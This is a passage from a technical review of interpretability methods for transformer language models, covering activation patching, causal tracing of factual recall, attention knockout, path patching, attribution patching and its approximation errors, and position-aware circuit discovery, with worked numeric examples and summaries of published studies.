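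The best route from the token containing the answer was a single jump to the final position in 94% to 100% of prompts, depending on the group. This suggests a simpler score, the largest attention weight from the final position to that token in any layer. RIFT beat this score by 0.03 to 0.20, so following the whole route helps, though sometimes only slightly. Scoring a route by its weakest connection alone did as well as RIFT in four of the nine groups and slightly worse in the others. Jin and colleagues added these comparisons after the main test, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table.

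The layer where the jump occurs may be where the model reads the answer. For Qwen3 on the synthetic tasks, 87% of the jumps occurred at the 20th of 28 layers in the smaller models or the 25th of 36 in the larger one. Nobody has yet tested this interpretation by intervening at those layers.

Adding the lengths of value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, did not improve RIFT. Correlations were about the same on the synthetic tasks and slightly lower on Wikipedia questions, probably because the 12 tested tokens were ordinary words and letters, while the correction matters most for separators and punctuation. Value lengths could still matter when scoring a whole prompt, including an attention sink at its first token.

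RIFT's scores are also always positive and are the same for every answer the analyst asks about. RIFT predicted the signed effects of replacements less well, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.47, but still did better than the baselines. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use attention weights, but as inputs to an estimator trained on the effects of removing text.

The evidence so far covers prompts of at most 307 tokens, models with at most 4 billion parameters and answers of one token. Of the 576 prompts, 448 were synthetic, and the Wikipedia questions included only those the models answered correctly. RIFT also needs the full attention matrix of every layer, which commonly used fast attention code doesn't return. The baselines were the standard versions of rollout and flow. Abnar and Zuidema had suggested correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to, and *Attention Flows for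 General Transformers* normalises flow in decoders, but Jin and colleagues didn't test either correction. Some of RIFT's large advantage might therefore disappear against a corrected baseline.

It also isn't clear why one route should be enough. If attention weights fully described how information moves, rollout would be the better method because it adds up all the routes. Jin and colleagues suggest that content travels mainly through a few strong routes, which fits earlier findings that particular heads specialise in copying and retrieval. Another possible reason is that vectors from many weak routes point in different directions and partly cancel, whereas rollout adds the routes' weights as positive numbers. Neither explanation has been proved. A model that combined many weak pieces of evidence to reach its answer would be a harder test for RIFT than one that looked up a letter.

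## Patching the internal state at one layer and position

RIFT's routes suggest that a model often reads its answer at one layer. Activation patching can test this by changing the internal state at one layer and position and measuring the effect on the prediction. Patching leaves the rest of that layer unchanged, so the result shows whether that position carried relevant information at that layer.

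### Filling a grid of layers and positions

The method usually needs two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda pair a clean prompt about the Colosseum with a corrupted prompt about the Louvre. Suppose the prompts are "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Louvre is in the city of", with one token per word, and the metric is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The procedure has four steps:

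1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save the internal state $x_i^l$ at every layer and position, and record the metric $m_{\text{clean}}$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record $m_{\text{corr}}$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but after layer $l$ overwrite the state at position $i$ with the saved clean state. Let the later layers run on the result and record $m_{l,i}$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and position.

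Dividing by the total difference between the prompts gives a convenient score:

$$R_{l,i} = \frac{m_{l,i} - m_{\text{corr}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}.$$

The score is 0 if restoring the state has no effect and 1 if it restores the whole difference. The scores fill a grid with one row per layer and one column per position. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so this seven-token prompt takes 336 patched runs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would take 48,000, which is why researchers often estimate the grid from gradients instead.

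### Sufficient states and necessary states

The analyst can also run the clean prompt, insert one corrupted state, and measure how much the metric drops. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising", and they call restoring a clean state "denoising". Denoising tests whether the clean state is sufficient to bring back the answer while the rest of the prompt stays corrupted, and noising tests whether the clean state is necessary.

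These tests can give opposite results. Take the two clues from the section on token replacement, and let the corrupted prompt lack both.

| | Either clue suffices | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one clue in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupt one clue in the clean run | 0 | 1 |

Replacing a token is the same as corrupting its state before the first layer, so the bottom row matches the leave-one-out scores. Running the top row's test as well lets an analyst tell redundant clues from cooperating ones, which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can't do. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that grade responses), offers both tests and interprets them the same way. It corrupts by default, which would make redundant components look unimportant.

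The state at a position can be sufficient for a prediction even when the token there isn't, because the state may also contain information from earlier tokens. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, suppose we replace both tokens with random words. Restoring either embedding alone does nothing, because the neuron responds only to the mixture of the two. Restoring the state at "Peace" after the first layer fully restores the prediction "Prize", because a head has already copied "Nobel" there.

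Restoring the states at every position in a layer always brings back the clean prediction, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. If each of those states has a low score on its own, the prediction must depend on information from several positions at that layer.

### What a pair of prompts can reveal

Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Because of the causal mask, the states at positions before the first differing token are identical in the two runs at every layer. Patching any of these states changes nothing, so their scores are exactly zero.

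| Corrupted prompt | First difference | Positions that must score zero |
|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in the city of" | "Louvre" | "The" |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" | "country" | "The", "Colosseum", "is", "in", "the" |

The country prompt helps find what determines which fact the model recalls. But it gives "Colosseum" a score of zero at every layer, even though the model would have no basis for answering "Rome" without that word. An instruction at the start of both prompts would also score zero, whether or not the model followed it. Scoring the instruction requires a pair of prompts with different instructions.

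Later positions can also have forced zeros, but only in the embedding row. The word "city" has the same embedding in the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so restoring that embedding has no effect. A nonzero score further up the column means the state at "city" has picked up information about the landmark.

Different small changes to a prompt isolate different kinds of information, and Heimersheim and Nanda list several for the John-and-Mary prompt. Swapping the two names in the first sentence changes their order but keeps "Mary" as the answer, so it can reveal where the model stores the order of the names. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts are then identical up to that word, so the first "Mary" scores zero at every layer, even though the model gets the original answer from that position. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition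 and reveals components that detect it.

The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. *reward-lens* uses a preferred and a rejected response as its pair, so users don't have to write one. But two responses to the same question differ only after the question ends, so no token of the question can receive a score if the reward model reads from left to right. The library handles unequal lengths by copying states only up to the shorter length. Position 40 might then be a verb in one response and a comma in the other, which makes its score hard to interpret.

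An analyst can avoid the second prompt by overwriting a state with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Tokens before position $p$ can then receive nonzero scores. But these methods remove everything the state contained, so the analyst no longer controls which information changes. Zeros also put the model in a condition that never occurred in training.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used restoration to find where a model recalls a fact, a method they called causal tracing. Their prompts were 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. They then restored one state at a time and recorded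 the probability of the right answer.

The noise lowered this probability from about 27% to 8.5% on average, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. However, an appendix lists the probability after this restoration as 15.0%, which would be a recovery of only 6.5 points. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each fact, restoring one state at that token raised the average to 19.5%.

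Effects in the grid were large at the final position in the last layers and at the subject's last token in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. To see what the model did at the subject's last token, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP or attention blocks instead of whole states. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so they restored outputs from ten consecutive layers at a time. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

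They also restored the state at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoration no longer helped for states in the lowest layers, but it still did for states in higher layers. This suggests that the MLP blocks between these layers use the subject's name to retrieve facts about it, after which the state's effect no longer depends on MLP outputs at that position.

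Sometimes the first word of a name matters more than its last token. When GPT-2 XL recalled the company behind "Windows Media Player", restoring states at "Windows" had the decisive effect. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", restoring states at "Mitsubishi" did. In both names, the first word is enough to determine the answer.

The main pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and it persisted when Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject. But the noise has to be strong because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can recover the right answer by itself if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiment. Zhang and Nanda recommend substituting another subject instead, partly because noisy embeddings may make the model behave abnormally. With noise, the choice of metric also determined whether the last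 or the middle tokens of the subject had the larger effect, as described earlier.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the tracing experiment and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported. Many individual facts lack the two separate regions seen in the averages, and the separation was less clear when the model had to make a verb agree with its subject. A high average at the subject's last token is therefore a reason to look there first, but weak evidence about any one prompt.

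### How information leaves the subject

Causal tracing finds states that contain useful information. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) investigates which layers move that information. Its method, attention knockout, sets the score between a query at position $r$ and a key at position $c$ to $-\infty$ before the softmax, in every head of the chosen layers. This makes the attention weight zero, so position $r$ can't attend to position $c$ in those layers. As in the four-position example, the measured effect includes the effect of redistributing the lost weight to other positions.

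For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They blocked attention from the final position to the subject in a window of layers (nine for GPT-2 XL, five for GPT-J), then moved the window through the model. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60% of its original value. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effects in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the subject.

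When this reading occurs, the state at the subject's last token already contains much more than a name. Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". After common words were filtered out, close to 50% of the tokens from the upper layers appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the same rate averaged only 19.3% for the best token embedding in each subject's name. Cancelling the early MLP updates lowered the rate in later layers by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. The unembedding matrix is designed for final states, so it gives only a rough picture of earlier ones, but the effect of cancelling MLP updates agrees with causal tracing.

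Attention then selects one fact from this collection. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output at the final position had the model's answer as its top token in at least one layer. The rate fell to 30.2% when the final position couldn't attend to the subject. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent token. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's state with one from an earlier layer, before the MLP blocks had added most of the facts, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

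The position of the important state thus changes with depth, which affects the results of patching. In a simplified example, all the information about the landmark stays at "Colosseum" until two heads at the final position read it, one in layer 20 and one in layer 24. Each head supplies half of the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and the two contributions add.

| State restored after layer | "Colosseum" | "is" to "city" | "of" (final position) |
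|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 23 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 24 to 48 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After layer 24, the state at "Colosseum" may still contain all the model's information about the building, but restoring it has no effect because no later head reads it. A zero at a middle position in a late layer may therefore mean that the information has already moved to another position. To find out whether the position ever mattered, the analyst has to check its scores in earlier layers. The layers where the score falls at that position and rises elsewhere show when the information moved.

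Knockout can miss some of this movement. Geva and colleagues warn that information may cross before the blocked layers, so they block several layers at once. A head above the window might also still attend to the subject. The final position may therefore have used information from the blocked tokens even when the drop is small.

Neither method identifies the weights that store a fact. Geva and colleagues note that other researchers have changed facts by editing weights outside the places that localisation methods had identified.

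### Factual recall in newer models

These studies all used models from the GPT family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 versions built on Llama and Qwen, using 100 facts that the model completed correctly. Restoring states at the subject's last token in the early layers remained effective across the families, so the pattern of positions seems fairly general. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

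The blocks involved seemed to differ between models. In GPT and most Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effects. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek versions built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects. But these results conflicted with a second test, in which Choe and colleagues restored the clean state and then held the most influential attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

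| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLP held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues suspect that information bypassed the blocked attention. In a third test, they set the attention or MLP outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely output tokens were related to the subject. In the Qwen-based models, zeroing the attention outputs in early layers greatly reduced this count. They conclude that these models recall facts mainly through early attention.

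The third test doesn't establish this. Information about a name's earlier tokens can reach its last token only through attention. Without it, the model might be unable to identify the prompt's subject, wherever it stores the facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already found strong early attention effects at the subject's last token in GPT-J. It attributed them to the model recognising multi-token names, because a test that held attention corrupted suggested that attention wasn't important for recalling facts. The same explanation fits Qwen. The results also vary within families, since Llama-3.2 3B depended on early attention in the third test and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

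### Punctuation as a place to store summaries

A model can also store information at an intermediate word that has little to do with it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts of the form "I thought this movie was great, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 small, some heads move the sentiment directly from "great" and "loved" to the final position. Others write it to the last "movie", and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif, and they also found it at commas, full stops and names.

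To measure how much models depend on these summaries, researchers looked for a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment. One simple way to find one is to subtract the average state at negative adjectives from the average state at positive adjectives. Swapping only the component along such a direction between paired film reviews, in a single layer, reversed the model's judgement in up to 53.5% of pairs. This is more selective than patching the whole state because the rest of the state stays the same.

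Removing the sentiment component everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the sentiment information at these positions must have come from earlier words. Replacing a comma with a semicolon might barely change the prediction, because the semicolon's position could hold the same information. The comma would then correctly get a low score under token replacement and a high one under patching.

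Newer evidence suggests that summaries of this kind may be common. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from the internal state at a single token, using random passages from Wikipedia. In OPT, Phi and Llama models of different sizes, reconstruction worked best at punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst at nouns. But this shows only that a state contains information about earlier text, which the model might never use. The comma experiment is therefore better evidence that the prediction depends on such a state.

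Summary positions make a patching grid easy to misread. A high score at a comma in layer 15 may reflect information from an entire clause. To find which words supplied that information, the analyst can check lower layers, where the high scores should shift to those words, or corrupt one of the words and measure how the comma's state changes.

### Direct and indirect influence

Ordinary patching measures the combined effect of every route from the altered state to the output. If corrupting the state at "great" lowers the logit difference by 3, information from "great" may have reached the final position directly or through a later position. Path patching separates these possibilities by letting the change propagate along only some routes.

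To measure the direct influence of position $i$, the analyst runs the clean prompt, inserts the corrupted state at $i$, and holds the states at all other positions except the final one at their clean values. Only position $i$ and the final position can then respond. If the logit difference now falls by 1 instead of 3, the other 2 depended on changes at intermediate positions. If holding only the last "movie" at its clean value gives a fall of 1.5, then half of the total effect depended on a change in the state at that word. With several intermediate positions, the amounts measured for each may not sum to their combined effect, because the model can combine their information nonlinearly.

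The same idea works for individual components. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) describes a path by its sender and its receiver, usually two attention heads. The experiment sets the sender's output to its corrupted value, passes that change only to the receiver, and measures the effect. The search starts with the output logits as the receiver and tests every head as a sender. Heads with large effects then become receivers, and the search continues backward through the model.

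Heimersheim and Nanda use this to distinguish two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching, because patching either head A or head B changes the output in both. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it.

Path patching takes many more runs than ordinary patching. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs in which one head comes in an earlier layer than the other, before counting positions. Andersen and colleagues cut computation by 60% to 93% on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models by first discarding heads that seemed irrelevant to the task. They also found that a different set of heads could sometimes perform a task as well as or better than the set found by path patching, so a successful search doesn't show that the model has only one set of routes for the task.

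### When later components compensate

The rest of the model can compensate for a patch and hide its effect, which is called self-repair. In the John-and-Mary task, certain heads at the final position copy the correct name to the output. When researchers disable them, other heads that normally do little, called backup heads, start copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

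Compensation on this scale can change which component looks most important. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference and another adds 1. If backup heads replace 70% of the first head's contribution and none of the second's, disabling the first lowers the logit difference by 0.9 and disabling the second lowers it by 1.0, so the first head gets the lower score even though it contributes three times as much.

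Holding the later components at their clean values prevents them from compensating and reveals the first head's direct effect of 3. The difference between 3 and 0.9 is how much the later components changed the result. Backup heads can cause this gap, but so can heads that normally work against the right answer. A head that cancels part of a signal cancels less when the signal disappears, which also makes the measured fall smaller.

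Self-repair may distort position scores less than head scores. If a patch corrupts the state at "Mary" before any head has read it, a backup head that attends there will also read the wrong name. The backup head can compensate only if the right name is available elsewhere, such as at a second mention or a summary token. Attention knockout is more vulnerable to self-repair because it leaves the state at "Mary" intact, so a head outside the blocked layers can still read it.

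## Approximating patching effects at every position

Computing a patching grid exactly takes one run for each combination of layer and position. Attribution patching estimates the whole grid from two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the metric changes linearly as an activation moves from its original value to the patched one. When this assumption fails, the estimate can be several times too large or too small.

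### The linear estimate

Suppose we want to know what would happen if we inserted the corrupted state at layer $l$, position $i$ into the clean run. Let $x_i^l$ be the clean state, $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the corrupted state, and $g_i^l$ the gradient of the metric with respect to that state in the clean run. The estimated change in the metric is

$$\hat\Delta_{l,i} = g_i^l \cdot (\tilde{x}_i^l - x_i^l).$$

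One forward pass on each prompt gives the states. A backward pass from the clean metric gives the gradients at every layer and position, because it computes them all on the way to the embeddings. Each cell of the grid then requires one dot product between the gradient and the corrupted state minus the clean state. To estimate the effect of restoring clean states in the corrupted run, the analyst uses the gradients from the corrupted run and reverses the subtraction.

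In the embedding row, this is gradient times input with a different baseline. The score for "Colosseum" estimates the effect of changing it to "Louvre" instead of to a zero vector. Positions before the first difference between the prompts still score exactly zero.

For the two clues from earlier sections, the metric is $x + y - xy$ if either clue suffices. Its slope with respect to $x$ is 0 in the clean run, where both clues are present, and 1 in the corrupted run, where both are absent. These slopes equal the exact effects of corrupting one clue and of restoring one. The estimates are also exact when both clues are necessary, because in both cases the metric is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed. Errors come from curvature in the metric as a single state changes, so an interaction between two positions doesn't by itself cause an error.

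A simple example of a curved metric is $M(a) = a^2$, with a patch that changes $a$ from 1 to 0. The true change in the metric is −1. The slope at $a = 1$ is 2, so the linear estimate is $2 \times (-1) = -2$, twice the true change. The second-order term is half the second derivative times the square of the change in $a$, $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times (-1)^2 = 1$. Adding it gives −1, which is exact because a quadratic has no higher-order terms. If the patch instead changes $a$ from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 0, so the linear estimate is 0 even though the metric rises by 1.

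### Large changes in attention

Attention is curved in a way that is harder to approximate. Suppose a head attends to two positions, the first with value 1 and the second with value 0. Its output is the attention weight on the first position, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the first position's score minus the second's, before softmax. The table shows the effect of changing $s$ with a patch.

| Change in $s$ | True effect | Linear estimate | With second-order term | Five second-order steps |
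|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to −5 | −0.99 | −0.07 | −0.39 | −0.99 |
| 1 to −5 | −0.72 | −1.18 | −2.82 | −0.75 |

In the first row, the head starts with almost all its attention on the first position. Softmax is nearly flat there, so the linear estimate misses 93% of the effect. An analyst might discard the head as unimportant even though the patch completely reverses its attention pattern. In the second row, the head starts on the steep part of the curve, so the linear estimate is too large. Adding the second-order term increases the error because the curvature at the start doesn't last for the whole change. Dividing the change into five steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one gives a good estimate in both rows.

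### The source of the errors in real models

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the same expansion to language models. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation, the exact effect is

$$\Delta = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$ is the metric's Hessian with respect to that activation. The remainder $\Phi(\delta)$ shrinks with the cube of the size of the change, provided the Hessian itself changes smoothly along the way.

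Most of the error in these estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from curvature in the patched component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang measured this local curvature and found that the curvature of the final metric was 2 to 66 times as large across three families of models. The two had almost no correlation, and correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%. For a cell in a layer-by-position grid, the error comes from the rest of the network almost by definition, because a residual-stream state is a sum and has no activation function of its own.

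The correction requires only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, not the full Hessian, which has almost 17 million entries for a 4,096-dimensional state. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and a fixed $\delta$ gives $H\delta$, and another dot product with $\delta$ gives the second-order term. The multi-step version divides $\delta$ into $K$ parts and repeats the calculation at each intermediate state. The bound on the remaining error then falls in proportion to $1/K^2$.

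Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with exact patches of attention heads, using the log-probability of the correct token as the metric. For the John-and-Mary task, they swapped the names, and for factual prompts, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random one. They measured error as the average absolute error over the five components with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects.

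| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Llama, a single correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and the five-step version reduced it to 3.5%. On Pythia, a single correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches were too large for a second-order expansion, as in the second row of the attention example. The corrections barely helped on factual prompts, where an error of half the range is too large for ranking components.

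Curvature alone does not easily explain the remaining errors. Adding up the gradient over enough small steps gives the exact effect of a patch, so more steps should bring the error close to zero. But on factual prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the error was still 40.7% with the five-step correction and 40.6% with Integrated Gradients, which took ten steps along the same path. On Pythia's name prompts, Integrated Gradients did no better with 35 steps (about 18.5%) than with ten (17.3%). Since the two approximations agree so well with each other but not with the exact patches, the patches may have measured something slightly different, for example by altering a different set of positions. A metric that responds very unevenly along the path could also cause this.

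### Deciding which estimates to trust

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to identify bad estimates,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

which is the size of the second-order term relative to the linear estimate. For $a^2$, going from 1 to 0, it is 0.5. Values near 1 mean that the omitted curvature could change the sign of the effect. In GPT-2, one head on the John-and-Mary task ranked 7th by exact patching and only 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised it to 12th.

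The score tends to flag too many components. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so once an analyst has calculated it, a single correction takes no further work. The score is therefore mainly useful for choosing where to use more steps or an exact patch.

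An exact patch is often a better choice than a second-order correction. One backward pass gives the linear estimates for every state, but each second-order term concerns a change to one state alone, so each state needs its own Hessian-vector product. Zhang and Wang count that product as one forward pass and two backward passes. Patching the state takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. The Hessian helps explain why estimates fail, but using it to correct a large grid would take more computation than patching every state in the grid.

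Two other refinements keep the amount of compute closer to that of ordinary attribution patching. When a patch changes a query or a key, AtP* (2024) recalculates the head's softmax exactly and uses the linear estimate only after that step, which would remove the entire error in the two-position example. It also repeats the backward pass, leaving out one layer's gradient each time, because a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel and make it look unimportant. RelP (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which don't vanish when an activation function is saturated. Zhang and Wang left both methods out of their main comparison because the methods score components at a different level of detail, so the results don't show how much of the downstream error either would remove.

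*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. The correction is possible because many estimates on a single prompt are wrong in the same direction. Guided-AP patches a small sample that includes components with large, medium and small estimates. It subtracts each sampled component's estimate from its measured effect, then adds the median difference to every unmeasured component's estimate. For example, if the differences are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.9, it lowers all other estimates by 0.2. It uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

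With 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error for the MLP neurons of Gemma-2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to check only the largest estimates. A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts for the same task. It cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75% to 79%, but Zhang and colleagues project that it takes up to a few thousand prompts to save as much time as the measurements take.

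These experiments covered heads and neurons, and they would need some changes to cover a grid of positions. States before the first differing token have an effect and an estimate of exactly zero, so including them in the sample would pull the median towards zero. Learning errors across prompts would also require each position, such as position 7, to have the same role in every prompt.

### Edges between positions

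A grid scores each state but doesn't show which states exchanged information. Researchers who want this detail look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. Edge attribution patching scores the connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. The usual version adds up the scores for all positions, then keeps or discards the connection at every position.

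Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, score each connection separately at each position and add connections between positions. Each of these new connections belongs to an attention head. A head at position $t$ has three for every source position $t'$:

- The value edge replaces the value vector at $t'$ with its corrupted version, which changes what the head reads.
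- The key edge replaces the key at $t'$, which changes how strongly that position attracts attention.
- The query edge replaces the query at $t$, but only where the head compares it with the key at $t'$.

For each replacement, the method recalculates the head's output, including the softmax, and multiplies the change in output by the metric's gradient with respect to that output. Like AtP*, it avoids approximating the head's softmax, but it still uses a linear approximation for everything after the head.

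The four-position head from the first section shows why the edges should be separate. It had attention weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, values of 0, 5, 1 and 0, and an output of 2.1. Suppose a corrupted value lowers the 5 to 3, or a corrupted key or query halves a position's attention before the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

| Edge | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Value at position 2 | 1.30 | −0.80 |
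| Key or query for position 2 | 1.38 | −0.73 |
| Key or query for position 1 | 2.63 | +0.53 |

Position 1 still supplies nothing to the output, and its value edge would score zero if the corrupted value were also zero. But its key edge has a large effect because position 1 takes attention away from position 2.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) describes an earlier method that also finds heads at particular positions. The method separates out each component's contribution with equations, so it needs no training or hand-written examples.

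### What happens when scores are added across positions

Adding scores across positions can hide an important edge. If an edge scores 3 at one position and −3 at another, its total is zero. Adding scores can also rank a minor edge too high. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of ten positions gets a total of 5, more than an edge that scores 4 at one position and zero elsewhere. Haklay and colleagues call these problems cancellation and overestimation.

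A test for cancellation ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task in two ways. One ranking added absolute scores over positions and prompts. The other added signed scores over positions first, which allows cancellation, and then took absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data. The test for overestimation compared summed absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control. For the top 10% of edges, the differences shrank to about 12%, still far above the controls.

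These results show that the treatment of positions matters, but the sum is still valid for some purposes. To a first approximation, it estimates the effect of patching an edge at all positions together. If the two effects are 3 and −3, patching both would leave the metric unchanged, but this doesn't mean that the edge has no effect at either position.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether treating positions separately leads to better circuits. One task has prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. They used 500 prompts to choose a circuit's edges, disabled all other edges, and used another 500 prompts to measure how often the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. On GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and matched the full model about as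 well.

Part of this saving arises because an ordinary circuit must include a chosen edge at every position, even if the model uses it at only one. The smaller, position-specific circuits are still more informative for someone studying positions, because they show where in the prompt each connection matters.

### Prompts of different lengths

Comparing positions across prompts is simple only if every prompt follows the same template. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1347 to 13" have subjects of different lengths, so position 5 has a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans, so "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the subject span.

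The method first scores all the edges between individual tokens. It then sums the scores of edges connecting the same pair of spans and averages the result over the prompts. The sum is signed, so scores from different tokens within a span can still cancel. Longer spans make prompts easier to align but allow more cancellation.

Writing a schema takes some knowledge of how the model does the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had a language model write schemas. Giving it a mask of the tokens that scored highly on gradient times input improved the resulting circuits. On the years task, the language model kept all four digits of the first year together when it had no mask. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, which the answer depends on, as the human-written schema did.

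In GPT-2 small and Llama-3 8B, circuits from the masked schemas matched the full model about as well as those from human-written schemas. On the John-and-Mary task in Llama, the circuits from masked schemas did slightly better. But a schema requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt. A dataset that sometimes puts the question before the document and sometimes after it would need two analyses. Free-form conversations would be harder, since they may share no useful sequence of spans.

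### A check on a copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report more recent position-resolved scores in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then later "A B C", and must predict "D". They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. Prompts with rare and common tokens gave circuits with different edges, but the circuits largely worked on each other's prompts, so the different sets of edges seemed to perform the same computation.

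Each circuit included or excluded an edge at all positions together, so rare and common tokens could still have used the same edge at different positions. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues scored every edge separately at each position, using a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over ten steps. Between 64% and 74% of the total absolute score fell at the prediction position, depending on the model. The rest fell at the other four positions of the repeated prefix, decreasing towards its start. The 17 positions before the repeated prefix had scores of exactly zero in all 75 runs.

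These percentages assign each score to the position where a component operates, though the component's information may come from elsewhere. When a head at the prediction position reads "D" from the first sequence, the edge from that head to the output counts towards the prediction position. Everything that affects the prediction must reach that position by the last layer, so a large share there is normal for almost any task and doesn't mean that the last token supplied two thirds of the answer.

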